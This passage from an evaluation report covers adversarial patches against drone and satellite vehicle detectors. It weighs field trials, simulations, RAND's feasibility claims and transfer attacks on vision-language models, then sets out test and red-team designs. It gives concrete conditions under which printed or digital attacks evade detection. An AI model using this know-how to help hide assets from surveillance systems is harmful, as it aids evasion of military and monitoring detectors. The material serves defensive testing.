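They argue that a real gap between digital and physical attacks is more plausible because two independent studies, RAND's and Woo and Lee's, both support it. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite Du and colleagues as evidence that the attack does carry over to the physical world. But Woo and Lee's physical results are the same measurements as Du and colleagues', so the paper uses one set of videos to support both claims. Of the two studies cited for a gap, only RAND's is a separate field trial.

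### Height and angle

The simulation shows the effects of height and angle more clearly, because it can vary one while holding the other nearly constant. The next table covers nearly vertical views with the same pixel-labelling model. The width in pixels follows from the simulated camera's height and focal length.

| Height | Width of the 2-metre decal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 47 to 75 pixels | 69.1% |
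| 30 to 40 m | 36 to 47 pixels | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 28 to 36 pixels | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 23 to 28 pixels | 3.6% |

These results are the clearest support for the pixel argument. Each row rests on 55 to 68 views of the same three vehicles, so the percentages are rough, but a fall from 69% to 4% is far too large to be due to chance. If a patch had to be at least 47 pixels wide to work reliably, it would have to be about 14 metres wide in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. The squares that Czaja and colleagues added digitally to satellite scenes were 30 to 50 metres wide, which is consistent with that.

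Viewing angle has a similar effect. The success rate was 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical, 17.2% between 20 and 30 degrees, and 4.0% between 40 and 50 degrees. The attack failed in all 80 views beyond 60 degrees.

Distance again explains part of this. From a height of 40 metres and 60 degrees off vertical, the camera is 80 metres from the car, twice as far as from directly overhead. That halves both of the decal's apparent dimensions, and the oblique view of the roof halves one of them again. A decal that covers 36 by 36 pixels from overhead shrinks to 18 by 9, an eighth of the area. The optimiser had also used only views within 8 degrees of vertical. An attacker who expected a drone to approach from the side could compute the pattern for those angles or put it on the vehicle's side, so a tester shouldn't treat 60 degrees as a safe angle just because this decal stopped working there.

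The decal had too little effect on the detectors at any angle to show whether they follow the same pattern. Light mattered less than geometry in the simulation, with success rates of 17.4% in the morning, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening. But the simulated city had only clear weather, and the sunlit white car in the 2021 trial suggests that real glare could matter more.

All the printed patches in these trials were tested against old detectors. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, RetinaNet from 2017 and YOLOv3 from 2018. The results therefore provide very little evidence of how well a printed patch would work against a detector fielded in 2026.

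### Is one frame in a hundred enough?

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 99% successful attack still exposes a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds. That estimate depends on how the failures are spaced. In an endnote to their report, they assume that errors are uncorrelated from one frame to the next.

If the errors are uncorrelated, 3.3 seconds is only the average wait. About 37% of waits will be longer than that, and 5% will be longer than 10 seconds. But the detector would still almost certainly find the vehicle within a minute. At 30 frames a second, it would process 1,800 frames and find the vehicle in 18 of them on average, and the chance of missing it in every frame is about 1 in 70 million.

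The argument is much weaker if the failures cluster. Suppose they come in runs of 15 frames, or half a second. At an overall rate of 1%, a run then occurs only once every 50 seconds on average. If the runs begin at random moments, the detector has about a 30% chance of missing the vehicle for a whole minute. In general, the average wait for a run is 3.3 seconds multiplied by the number of frames in a typical run.

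Clustering also helps the defender. Most detectors produce some false boxes, so trackers often ignore isolated detections. A tracker might, for example, start a track only after three detections within five frames. If errors are uncorrelated, as RAND assumes, the vehicle's 18 detections in a minute would hardly ever fall that close together, and the tracker would start a track in only about one minute of video in 100. If the detections came in half-second runs, it would start one in about 70 minutes out of 100, because a single run is enough.

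The trials suggest that real failures cluster in time. The patches' effect varied with the camera's height, the angle, the car and possibly the light, and within a video most of these change slowly or not at all. When RAND's drone climbed past 100 feet, its models detected the Jeep again for as long as the drone stayed up there. A vehicle that a patch hides from one height and direction may stay hidden for an entire pass if the drone keeps to them. If the drone climbs or moves round to the side, the detector may pick up the vehicle for several seconds without interruption, which is plenty for a track. The 3.3-second figure describes neither case. A better guide is the longest gap between detections in actual footage, measured along the kinds of flight path that operators will use.

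## What must an attacker know, and how likely is an attack?

In both field trials with full-size vehicles, the attackers had a complete copy of the detector. A real opponent might know much less, perhaps only that the system uses a neural network. Zhang and colleagues at RAND found that attacks lose surprisingly little effectiveness when the attacker lacks inside knowledge. They still concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are infeasible in most military cases, mainly because of distance and cost.

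### What each piece of knowledge is worth

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, showing ten kinds of object such as cars, dogs and ships. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier that labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly, then attacked it with FGSM, the one-step gradient method. The white-box attacker computed the perturbation on the classifier itself. The other attackers had to train a substitute and rely on the attack also working against the original. An attacker who didn't know the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) guessed it wrongly, and one without the training data had to assemble a different set.

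| What the attacker knows | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

Secrecy helped very little here, since the attacker who knew nothing did 85% as much damage as the one who knew everything. A classifier with 18% accuracy is nearly useless, because random guessing among ten equally common categories is right 10% of the time.

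The figures from Zhang and colleagues hardly support their recommendation to give priority to protecting the parameters and the training data. Knowing the parameters added two points for an attacker who already had everything else, while knowing the architecture added three to six and knowing the data two to five. They concede in an endnote that revealing such details gave the attacker only minor advantages. Each condition also has only one result, so the one-point gap between the two attackers with partial knowledge probably means nothing.

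The experiment is a poor guide to a fielded detector. Accuracy under the white-box attack was so low that the experiment could show almost no benefit from full knowledge. A smaller perturbation might have shown clearer differences between the five attackers. The wrong guess about the architecture may also have been close to right. The main text gives the defender's network 64 hidden layers and the attacker's 32, while an endnote describes a simple three-layer network. The 64 and 32 may refer to the width of the layers, in which case the attacker had guessed a narrower version of the same design.

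The training data matter even more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that an attacker's substitute model closely resembles the real one. When they blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. Real sensors can differ much more than this blurring simulates. Van Lier and colleagues computed a pattern for daytime infrared video, and it lost most of its effect on detectors trained for other kinds of video.

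The task was also easy, because any wrong label counted as a success. Hiding a vehicle from a detector requires suppressing every box the detector would draw around it, and a substitute model that only approximates the detector may not be good enough for that. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary and advise the Department of Defense to repeat the measurement on its production models.

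Secrecy makes an attack harder to prepare, even where it does little to weaken the attack. An opponent who lacks the training data has to collect similar images, label them and train a substitute model. This is easy with photographs of dogs and ships but much harder with thermal images of a particular army's vehicles.

### RAND's case that hiding attacks are mostly infeasible

Zhang and colleagues consider an opponent who wants to keep a valuable asset hidden from AI systems that search images and radio signals. They assume the opponent must physically change the scene. To edit the images, the opponent would have to break into the defender's network, and an intruder there could launch more destructive attacks.

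RAND's first argument is that attackers face "high knowledge requirements," which the report's key findings list among the obstacles. That is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which an attacker with no knowledge of the model cut accuracy to 18%. The phrase fits the speech tests better, because the audio attack RAND chose needs full access to the model. For images, the remaining obstacle is building a good substitute for an unknown overhead detector. This is plausibly difficult, but RAND did not measure how difficult.

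The argument from viewing conditions is stronger. An opponent cannot choose the angle or distance from which the defender looks, or how the defender's software rescales the image. The drone trial showed how much height alone can matter. RAND contrasts its drone, about 0.4 kilometres from the Jeep, with an aircraft at 25,000 feet looking at a target 250 kilometres away. The aircraft's line of sight is less than two degrees from horizontal, so a flat pattern 10 metres long on a roof would look about 30 centimetres long, whatever the camera's resolution. This geometry does not apply to a satellite looking steeply down, or to a small drone that flies close to its target.

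The third argument is that simpler methods are cheaper and often work better. A camouflage net requires no knowledge of the model and can also fool a person. But Zhang and colleagues compared computed and simple methods only in audio. Speaker-identification software recognised 82% of Mandarin voice clips. A computed perturbation lowered this to 70%, added static to 56%, and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. The comparison was unequal because the computed attack was designed to make software transcribe the wrong words, not to disguise the speaker. RAND's claim about images rests on judgement, because it ran no matching test of a patch against a net or a tarpaulin.

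The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspects that some published results were cherry-picked. That is a good reason to discount success rates measured only by an attack's inventors.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND concede that patches are feasible for high-value targets that are relatively stationary or semi-permanent, but only for those, because the patches have to be so large. Many of the things governments most want to hide from satellites, such as missile bases and nuclear plants, fit that description.

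### Static sites and digital access

*An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), a conference abstract by Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, discusses arms control, where static sites matter more than moving vehicles. Monitors of arms-control agreements commonly use satellite images, and interest in using AI to speed up their work is growing. She warns that using AI could make the analysis less accurate and the systems less secure. Besides evasion and poisoning, she lists attacks that extract a model or infer its data. Both could give an evasion attacker the knowledge that RAND's black-box attacker lacked.

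*The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May, returned to these threats. It cites the work by Du and colleagues on patches printed for car roofs and by Czaja and colleagues on patches added to satellite scenes, but neither RAND's report nor the paper on RAND's field trial. An assessment of physical attacks needs both sets of results because the results of Du and colleagues' field trial conflict with those of RAND's.

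The owner of a static site has advantages that the driver of a Jeep lacks. Satellite orbits are predictable, so the owner can work out when a satellite will pass and from which angles it could photograph the site. She can also buy commercial images of the site and run them through several public detectors to see whether a pattern works. A hangar roof can hold an 18-metre pattern, which is too large for a car. These advantages weaken RAND's argument about uncontrolled viewing conditions, but they don't guarantee success against an unknown detector, and an analyst who opened the image would see the pattern.

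That argument doesn't apply to digital attacks, because an intruder who edits the image file doesn't have to worry about distance, angle or printing. The intruder can also use faint noise and computed fog, which nobody could reproduce outdoors. Zhang and colleagues call digital attacks a large attack surface but leave them out of their assessment because such attacks require a cyberattack.

An intruder could do more harm than hiding an aircraft, but a destructive attack reveals the intrusion, and the defender will then repair the network. Zhang and colleagues note that an opponent could instead manipulate data subtly and keep its access. That may be more useful to a state that wants to conceal a building site for two years. The intruder may not even need to enter the defender's own network. A commercial image can pass through a satellite operator, a ground station and a cloud service before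 it arrives, and a breach at any of them might be enough.

### Shared models make transfer easier

Developers often start from a published model instead of training a large one from scratch, and an attacker can download the same model. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps an attacker against vision-language models that analyze satellite images. In these models, an encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model generates text from them.

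The attack uses software to alter one image, for example of houses, so that an encoder produces numbers close to those it produces for a second image, for example of a car park. If the attack works, the victim model describes the houses as a car park. Fu and colleagues computed the changes without access to the victim models, using five public versions of CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and their captions. The objective compares the encoder's summaries of the two whole images and also compares small regions, using the half of the altered image's regions that matter most for the intended change. The software averages this objective over the five encoders, takes 300 steps of one grey level, and keeps every pixel value within 16 levels of the original.

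The researchers made 500 pairs of images from UC Merced and SIRI-WHU, two public sets of overhead scenes, and asked each model for one-sentence descriptions. A separate language model compared the description of the altered image with the attacked model's description of the target image. An attack counted as successful if the similarity score was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unaltered images never scored above 0.5.

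| Victim model | UC Merced images altered | SIRI-WHU images altered |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| GeoChat (for satellite images) | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat (for satellite images) | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5-mini (commercial) | 50.0% | 70.6% |

These are high rates for a targeted attack on models the attacker could not inspect. The best of eight earlier methods reached only 29.6% and 39.4% on GPT-5-mini. Shared components may explain part of the success, since LLaVA-1.5 and GeoChat both use a CLIP encoder. They can't fully explain it, because Qwen2.5-VL's developers trained their own encoder and the attack worked more often on that model than on the other two.

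Fu and colleagues write that the two models specialised for satellite images are more vulnerable than the others. They base this on a classification test that used ten pairs of scene categories, with 50 images from each category. In the captioning results, however, both specialised models resisted the attack better than the three general open models did. The captioning results cover six of the seven models in the set-up and omit Gemini-2.5-Flash.

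The results are much better evidence than the CIFAR-10 results that secrecy is weak protection against digital attacks, because the models are large and the images are overhead scenes, but their scope is still limited. The perturbation was twice as large as the one van Lier and colleagues chose for infrared video. The images were only 224 pixels square, and the task was to describe a whole scene rather than find a vehicle in it. The standard for success was also lenient, since a description needed a similarity score only just above 0.5. On GPT-5-mini, the average score was 0.50 in one direction and 0.61 in the other, so some of the descriptions counted as successful may match the target only loosely. Fu and colleagues did not print or photograph anything, or test a military system.

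### Tyres on bombers

The best-known field example, tyres placed on Russian bombers, involves no computation. A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and upper fuselage of a Tu-95 at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), tyres also appeared on Tu-160 bombers there and later on other types of aircraft.

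Some observers thought the tyres were meant to physically shield the aircraft from drones. The War Zone thought they were more likely meant to confuse missiles that compare an infrared view of the target with stored pictures. Ukraine had recently acquired missiles with infrared imaging seekers.

On 13 September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public event hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that with tyres on top of an aircraft's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (*AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, CSIS transcript, 2024). She called this a classic unclassified example. She did not mention Russia in that passage, name a model or give a success rate.

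The War Zone presented her remark as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose, which overstates what she said. Her statement is informed testimony that tyres can make computer vision fail, but it does not establish why Russian crews used them or whether they made any missile miss. A seeker can match stored pictures without a neural network, so the tyres may have been meant to defeat older software.

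If the crews did mean to fool a trained model, the tyres fit the definition of an adversarial example, just as RAND's corner reflector does. But the tyres are an improvised disguise rather than a computed pattern, and anyone can lay them without a copy of the model. They probably work because the training images contain no aircraft covered in tyres. A developer can fill that gap with new labelled images, but Moore was concerned about speed. If retraining takes six months, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again.

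The War Zone also describes silhouettes of bombers painted on the tarmac at Engels-2 and new paint schemes on warships of the Black Sea Fleet. It does not report that anyone computed these designs to fool a recognition model, so the tyres, silhouettes and ship paint do not confirm that computed patterns have been used in wartime. A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that they have not been used, because a defender who misses a hidden object may never find out, and one who does find out has good reason not to disclose it.

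The tyres are some evidence for both sides. They are cheap and need no knowledge of the model, as RAND would predict. But they were also used on parked bombers, and RAND accepts that large patches are feasible on stationary, valuable targets of that kind.

The distance argument may also weaken over time. The War Zone reported in 2024 that AI-driven targeting was starting to appear in Ukraine and was likely to spread to simpler weapons that armies can use in large numbers. A small attack drone flies to within a few metres of its target, where its camera can resolve a printed pattern in detail. But the pattern might not work for long enough to save the vehicle, because the drone may already have locked on from further away.

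### Four questions about an opponent

Neither side gives a probability of attack, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one. That would require a record of past attacks on similar systems, and a successful hiding attack leaves little trace. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest assessing each system by what its mission needs from the AI, then asking four questions about the threat. The answers below are for two hypothetical systems.

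| Question | Satellite watch on one missile base | Drone detector that follows vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Does the opponent want to interfere? | Yes, if it is hiding construction there | Yes, for a few important vehicles |
| What could it plausibly do? | Paint roofs, cover equipment, or alter images at a supplier | Use nets, tarpaulins or printed patches |
| What would that cost? | Little for paint or covers, much more for a breach | Little per vehicle, though a patch may fail when the drone changes height |
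| What could the defender do, and at what cost? | Have an analyst open every image, which is cheap for one site | Look from another height or angle, which costs flying time |

Published research mostly addresses whether an attacker has the means to attack, not whether it has a motive. A state that can compute an excellent patch may have no use for it, because it can move the asset indoors. Another state may have a strong motive but settle for a cruder method, such as placing tyres on the asset. The effort required also depends on what the attacker can already do. For example, an intelligence service that has already broken into an imagery supplier needs little extra effort to alter a file.

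The harm to the defender depends mostly on how soon someone notices the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours, and retraining personnel takes weeks. They give no fixed time for noticing the attack, which depends on luck, on how often people make spot checks and on statistical alerts. People discover decoys when they investigate the false alarms, but a hidden vehicle triggers no alarm to investigate. For the missile base, an analyst can check every image without the detector. When searching a whole country for unknown bases, though, checking every image would take all the labour the detector was supposed to save.

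## How should a test team design the trials?

Once a team knows which opponents matter, it needs more than one kind of trial to measure what their attacks would do to the system. A computer can try thousands of patterns on stored images overnight, but this leaves out the effects of printing, the weather and often the real camera. A flight over a real vehicle includes all three, but few teams can afford more than a hundred or so. It therefore makes sense to run the computer tests first and use the results to decide which flights to run.

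| Step | Question it answers | Main cost | False conclusion it invites on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the threat model | What does the attacker want, know and control? | Meetings with operators and intelligence staff | The attack looks unlikely on paper, so nobody needs to test it |
| 2. Set a requirement | How much harm can the mission tolerate? | Getting the system's owner to commit to a number | The number is precise, so it must be the right one |
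| 3. Attack the model digitally with full knowledge | What is the worst error the team can find? | Specialist staff, and access to the model | An opponent could do this in the field |
| 4. Take away the attacker's knowledge | How much does the attack depend on inside information? | Labelled images and substitute models | Secrecy will protect the system |
| 5. Simulate the sensor | From what distances and angles might the attack still work? | Building the simulation and checking it against real images | The real camera will behave like the simulated one |
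| 6. Fly field trials | Does the printed patch work in the chosen conditions? | Aircraft, vehicles, crews and range time | A patch that failed on the day will always fail |
| 7. Test the whole system | Does the operator still get the right answer? | Operators' time | The operator noticed, so the detector is sound |

If a printed patch works much better in flight trials than the simulation predicted, the team needs to go back and correct the simulation before anyone relies on its other results.

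### From a threat model to a requirement

A threat model has to be precise enough that an outsider could attack the system within its rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of defences, gives the example of an attacker who knows the model completely, uses gradient-based methods, and may add a perturbation with a Euclidean length below 1.5. Anyone can check a claim of robustness against that attacker. But the perturbation limit has little relevance to an opponent who puts a printed pattern on a roof and is limited by the roof's size, the available materials and access to the site.

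The *Scenarios* documentation for Armory, a testbed that Two Six Labs built with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, sets out what the attacker may do in each test. In tests of object detection in satellite images, the attacker may use a patch smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. At 30 centimetres per pixel, that allows a square almost 30 metres wide, which would fit on a hangar but not on a vehicle. In tests of overhead scene classification, a patch may cover up to a quarter of the image, and testers use their "own judgement" to limit faint noise. Declared limits make results easier to compare between laboratories, but a team still has to work out what those limits would mean in a real attack.

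Suppose a base wants a drone system to detect and track vehicles on its approach road. The threat model might state that the opponent has a copy of the detector, can print a patch up to 1.2 metres wide for a vehicle's roof, cannot reach the video link, and wants to drive up to the fence unnoticed. The system might then be required, with any such patch, to start a track within five seconds of the vehicle entering the picture in at least 90% of passes, and to start no more than one false track an hour.

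Setting each number in advance prevents anyone from choosing it after seeing the results. The requirement limits false tracks because a developer could otherwise meet the rest of it by lowering the detection threshold until the system reported shadows as vehicles. No trial can cover every possible patch, so the team tests the strongest ones it can find.

### Finding the worst case

The digital attack should include the same resizing, compression and tiling as the real processing chain, and use the threshold that operators will use. The team needs separate images for computing patches, for choosing the best patch and for the final score. Otherwise the score will include images the attacker has already used, which was a weakness of the satellite patch experiment by Czaja and colleagues. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence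 Office, warns that testers will almost certainly get the split between training and test data wrong the first time, and should save some data for later.

Test teams usually have more trouble finding someone who can redesign an attack when it fails than finding enough computing time. Optimising a patch on 500 images, with 200 passes through the set, takes 100,000 runs of the detector. At 20 runs a second, that is about 83 minutes, or 14 hours for ten patches from different random starts.

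If the system has a defence, the test team usually has to redesign the attack, because an attack that ignores the defence may fail for trivial reasons. In one of Armory's examples, the testers computed the perturbation for overhead scenes on the model without JPEG compression. Accuracy under that attack was 6% without compression and 40% with it. The 40% therefore applies to an opponent who doesn't know about the defence. An adaptive attack, which takes the compression into account, might reduce accuracy much further.

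A defence can also stop an attack by hiding the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose software rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8. Values of 97, 98 and 99 all become 96, so the calculated slope at 97 is zero and PGD does not change the pixel. But raising the value to 101 makes it round to 104, which may well change the label. An adaptive attack could still find that change.

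*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist for avoiding common mistakes in testing defences. Its items include a precise threat model, adaptive attacks, accuracy without an attack, a varied set of attacks, and evidence that the attacks have converged. Completing the checklist doesn't guarantee a good test. The current version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers it item by item, but its threat-model entry mainly lists defences that its model lacks, such as a detector of altered images, and doesn't state what the attacker may change.

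*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how to build adaptive attacks, using thirteen published defences as examples. The researchers read each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, studied the source code, and designed attacks to test their guesses. They wanted to find out whether the original evaluations were adequate, and they accept that some of the defence techniques may improve robustness. A test team can work the same way, starting from the developer's design documents instead of a paper.

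Later work supports the same rule. For image classifiers, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) repeats that defences relying on hidden gradients often fail under adaptive attack, and adds that adaptive attacks without access to the model remain largely unexplored. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argue that a convincing test needs attackers who adapt to the defence.

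### Signs that the attack was too weak

A low attack success rate may mean that the detector is robust or that the testers attacked it badly, and a team that tried only one method can't tell which. Attacks that follow gradients, attacks that query the system without using gradients, and attacks computed on a substitute model fail for different reasons, so a low rate for all three is much better evidence of robustness than a low rate for one.

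Another warning sign is that more computation doesn't help the attacker. Suppose PGD succeeds on 30% of images after 10 steps and still on 30% after 1,000. The attack may have converged, or the gradient may be useless. If the loss rises steeply and levels off at a similar height from ten random starts, the attack has probably converged. If the loss hardly rises, something is blocking the gradient.

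The team should also plot the attack's success rate against the maximum perturbation allowed. The rate should rise as this limit grows, and it must reach 100% when the attacker may change every pixel by any amount, because she could then replace the whole picture with one of an empty road. If the curve levels off below 100%, at 60% for example, the attack is faulty.

An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, because they can also run any black-box attack. If a patch from a substitute model hides 50% of the vehicles and the white-box patch hides only 30%, the team should report a worst case of at least 50% while it looks for the fault.

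### Taking the attacker's knowledge away

In the next set of tests, the team repeats the attack with less information each time. For the base's drone system, the team might start with a complete copy of the detector, then withhold the parameters, then the training images, and finally the type of network. Removing one item at a time shows which is worth keeping secret. If the opponent could never see the system's output, the team can leave attacks that rely on queries until last.

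A transfer attack can fail because the patch transfers poorly or because it was weak to begin with, so the team should check that the patch works on the substitute before trying it on the real detector. If it hides 90% of vehicles from the substitute but 20% from the real detector, transfer is poor. If it hides only 25% from the substitute, the patch is weak, and the team learns little about whether secrecy protects the real detector. Training several substitutes also helps, because one may resemble the real detector more closely than the others.

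Reports should spell out what the attacker knew, because the usual labels vary in meaning. In Armory's documentation, a "grey-box" attacker knows the model but not the defence. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for the tester's own access. It calls one detector a grey box because the training images are public but too numerous for the team to view.

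### Simulating the camera

Simulation can cover far more conditions than flights can. Ten heights, five angles and four kinds of light make 200 combinations, or 600 images per vehicle if each combination appears with no patch, with a control patch and with the adversarial patch. The team uses these images to find where the adversarial patch's effect fades, so that it can fly on both sides of that point.

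The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source library from the software company Kitware, alters images to imitate changes in the scene, the sensor and later processing. It simulates ordinary degradation, not attacks, so the team has to add the adversarial patch separately. The team should add it before simulating blur, noise and compression, because all of these would also affect the image of a real patch.

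NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), from Kitware, calls the simulated results "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them as a model's only validation. By February 2026, Kitware had verified the software's calculations but was still comparing its output with real degraded images. The default settings assume visible-light colour images, so infrared and radar need their own parameters. Applying blur and then noise may also produce different results from a real camera, where the effects interact. *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* (RichardWebster and Veenhuis, 2026), also from Kitware, still calls field data the "gold standard" and uses simulation to find where a model is most fragile.

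Green screens offer a compromise between simulating adversarial patches and printing them. One of Armory's datasets contains photographs of 15 scenes with green boards, using three board shapes, three distances, three heights and three camera angles, for 81 combinations per scene. Software replaces the green area with any pattern and adjusts it to the recorded light. A test team could spend a day filming vehicles from the air with green boards on their roofs, then try hundreds of patches on the footage, but this would not test the effects of real ink or glare.

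Seif and colleagues propose treating all these results as one body of evidence. Teams would summarise the developer's tests, document how realistic each test was, establish how the tests relate to one another, combine results from different levels of access, and find computational methods for merging all the evidence. They illustrate this with drone video at original quality and in two blurred versions, and with two drones whose cameras differ in quality.

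Relating one kind of test to another is the hard part. Seif and colleagues say that methods for doing this need adapting to AI systems, but they give no formula. A team can start by reproducing a few of its flights in the simulator. If the simulator predicts that a patch lowers a vehicle's score to 0.2 and the real footage gives 0.6, the simulator is missing something. The team then shouldn't use it to fill the gaps between flights until it has found the cause.

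### Planning the flights

The field trials by Du and colleagues and by RAND left questions that a better design could have answered. In the car park results, for instance, the effects of paint and sunlight couldn't be separated. A factorial design avoids this problem by testing every combination of factor levels. For the base's drone system, the team might choose two levels for each of five factors.

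| Factor | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Height when directly overhead | 40 m | 80 m |
| Viewing angle | Vertical | 45 degrees off vertical |
| Light | Low sun | High sun |
| Vehicle type | Pickup | Van |
| Patch width | 0.6 m | 1.2 m |

If the drone stayed at a height of 40 metres and looked down at 45 degrees, it would be 57 metres from the vehicle, and the team couldn't separate the effect of angle from that of distance. To keep the distance constant, the drone should fly the angled passes at 28 metres instead of 40, and at 57 metres instead of 80. The patch widths are chosen to test whether pixel count is what matters. If one pixel covers 1 centimetre at 40 metres, the small patch at 40 metres and the large patch at 80 metres both span 60 pixels, so the two should have about the same effect if it is.

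Five factors with two levels each give 32 combinations. The team flies each combination with a clean roof, with a control patch and with the adversarial patch, which makes 96 passes. A clean roof has no patch size, so each clean condition occurs twice. These repeats show how much the result varies when the team makes no deliberate change.

The schedule depends on the light. The team could fly two sessions with a low sun and two with a high sun, all on different days. Each session has 24 passes and covers all eight combinations of height, angle and vehicle. Half of these combinations use the large patch and half use the small one, balanced across the other factors. The second session in the same light swaps the sizes. At five minutes per pass, a session takes two hours. A team with half the budget could fly one session in each kind of light, 48 passes in total, but would be less able to separate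 the effects of factors acting together.

The team should randomize the order of passes within each session. If it flew all the clean passes at seven o'clock and all the adversarial ones at nine, a change in the sun or haze could look like an effect of the patch. The team can't randomize the sun's height from pass to pass, so the sample size for comparing low and high sun is four sessions, not 96 passes.

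The control patch should use the same paper, ink, frame and fixing as the adversarial one, so that only the pattern differs. The decal experiments by Shrestha and colleagues showed that the choice of control can greatly change the apparent effect. The team should test several plain and random designs digitally and print the most damaging one as the control. A second control would add 32 passes. Each vehicle should carry every kind of patch, because the pickup may be easier or harder to detect than the van.

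A patch may also fail because someone printed or mounted it badly. The team can check this with a few extra passes at 20 metres, where the simulation predicts a strong effect. If the patch does nothing even there, the main trial can't show whether the detector is robust.

### Counting passes, not frames

A 20-second pass at 30 frames a second contains 600 frames, so a trial of 96 passes produces 57,600. Missed detections tend to cluster within a pass, so these frames are not independent tests. Counting each one separately would make a chance difference between two passes look like strong evidence.

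The team should record one set of results for each pass, including whether the system started a track within five seconds, the longest gap between detections, and the number of false tracks. A satellite positioning logger on the vehicle gives its true location. The next table shows invented results for passes in which the system failed to start a track in time.

| Roof | Lower height | Greater height | All passes |
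|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 2 of 32 |
| Control patch | 5 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 9 of 32 |
| Adversarial patch | 15 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 20 of 32 |

The adversarial patch caused 11 more failures than the control, 10 of them at the lower height. At the greater height the difference was one pass, which is too small to be meaningful with 16 passes in each group. The pattern therefore seems to work only when the drone is close. The base's requirement allows failures in at most 10% of passes, and the control patch alone caused failures in 28%. Making the detector resist computed patterns would not be enough here, because an opponent could cover the roof with a plain sheet and still evade detection too often.

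If the adversarial patch had done no better than the control, the result would apply only to that patch in those conditions. The team can reduce the risk of picking a patch that happens to work poorly by using the best three from the simulation, each in about a third of the adversarial passes, though it would then have too few passes to compare them with each other.

### Adding the tracker and the operator

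The test team can also use the flight recordings to test the whole system. Seif and colleagues describe one such system, in which a YOLOv3 detector and a tracker follow people and vehicles in drone video and a third stage plots their paths on a map. Most of the detector's missing or incorrect positions were near the edges of the frame. A vehicle should therefore take the same route through the frame in clean and patched passes. Otherwise, the route may account for any difference between the two results.

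Each analyst should watch only one of the three recordings of each combination, or 32 of the 96, because analysts would start to recognise a combination they saw repeatedly. Those 32 should be split as evenly as possible among clean, control and adversarial passes. Three analysts then cover all the recordings once, and nine cover them three times. The team should also add footage of empty road, since analysts who see a vehicle in every clip will learn to expect one. With 96 empty clips, each analyst watches 128 clips of 20 seconds, which takes about 43 minutes.

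The analysts shouldn't know which vehicles carry patches. The team could warn half the analysts that an opponent may be using patches, to see whether a briefing helps enough to justify giving one. It should score what the mission needs, such as whether the analyst raises the alarm before the vehicle reaches the fence, and record the detector's results separately. If analysts catch most of the vehicles the detector misses by watching the raw video, the base is protected only while someone is watching the video.

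### Giving the job to a red team

A separate red team can check assumptions that the people who wrote the threat model take for granted. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, adapt a red-team method from Sandia National Laboratories in the US. It has eight steps:

1. Define the goal, the scope and the threat models.
2. Staff an independent team that includes experts in machine learning and in attacks on it.
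3. Gather documents and interview the developers.
4. Find where data, configuration files and outputs meet the model.
5. Identify weaknesses and plan how to exploit them.
6. Carry out the attacks and the performance tests.
7. Work out what the results mean for the mission.
8. Report the findings, including anything the team could not assess.

Independence protects the testers' careers and their working relations with the developers, so they have less reason to soften bad news. The final step is just as important, because without it a reader may assume that an attack missing from the report had failed. In Smith's (2023) slides on the same method, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, the system's owner rates her concerns at the start. At the end, the team matches the weaknesses it found to those concerns, which makes it harder to fill a report with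 clever but irrelevant attacks.

The method covers more than the model's input. An intruder could replace the saved model, alter data on its way to the model, or edit a configuration file. At the base, raising the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 might hide most vehicles without any patch. Under the base's threat model, the opponent can't reach the video link, and a red team would test whether that is true. The method still assumes that someone else is carrying out a full cyber assessment of the wider system.

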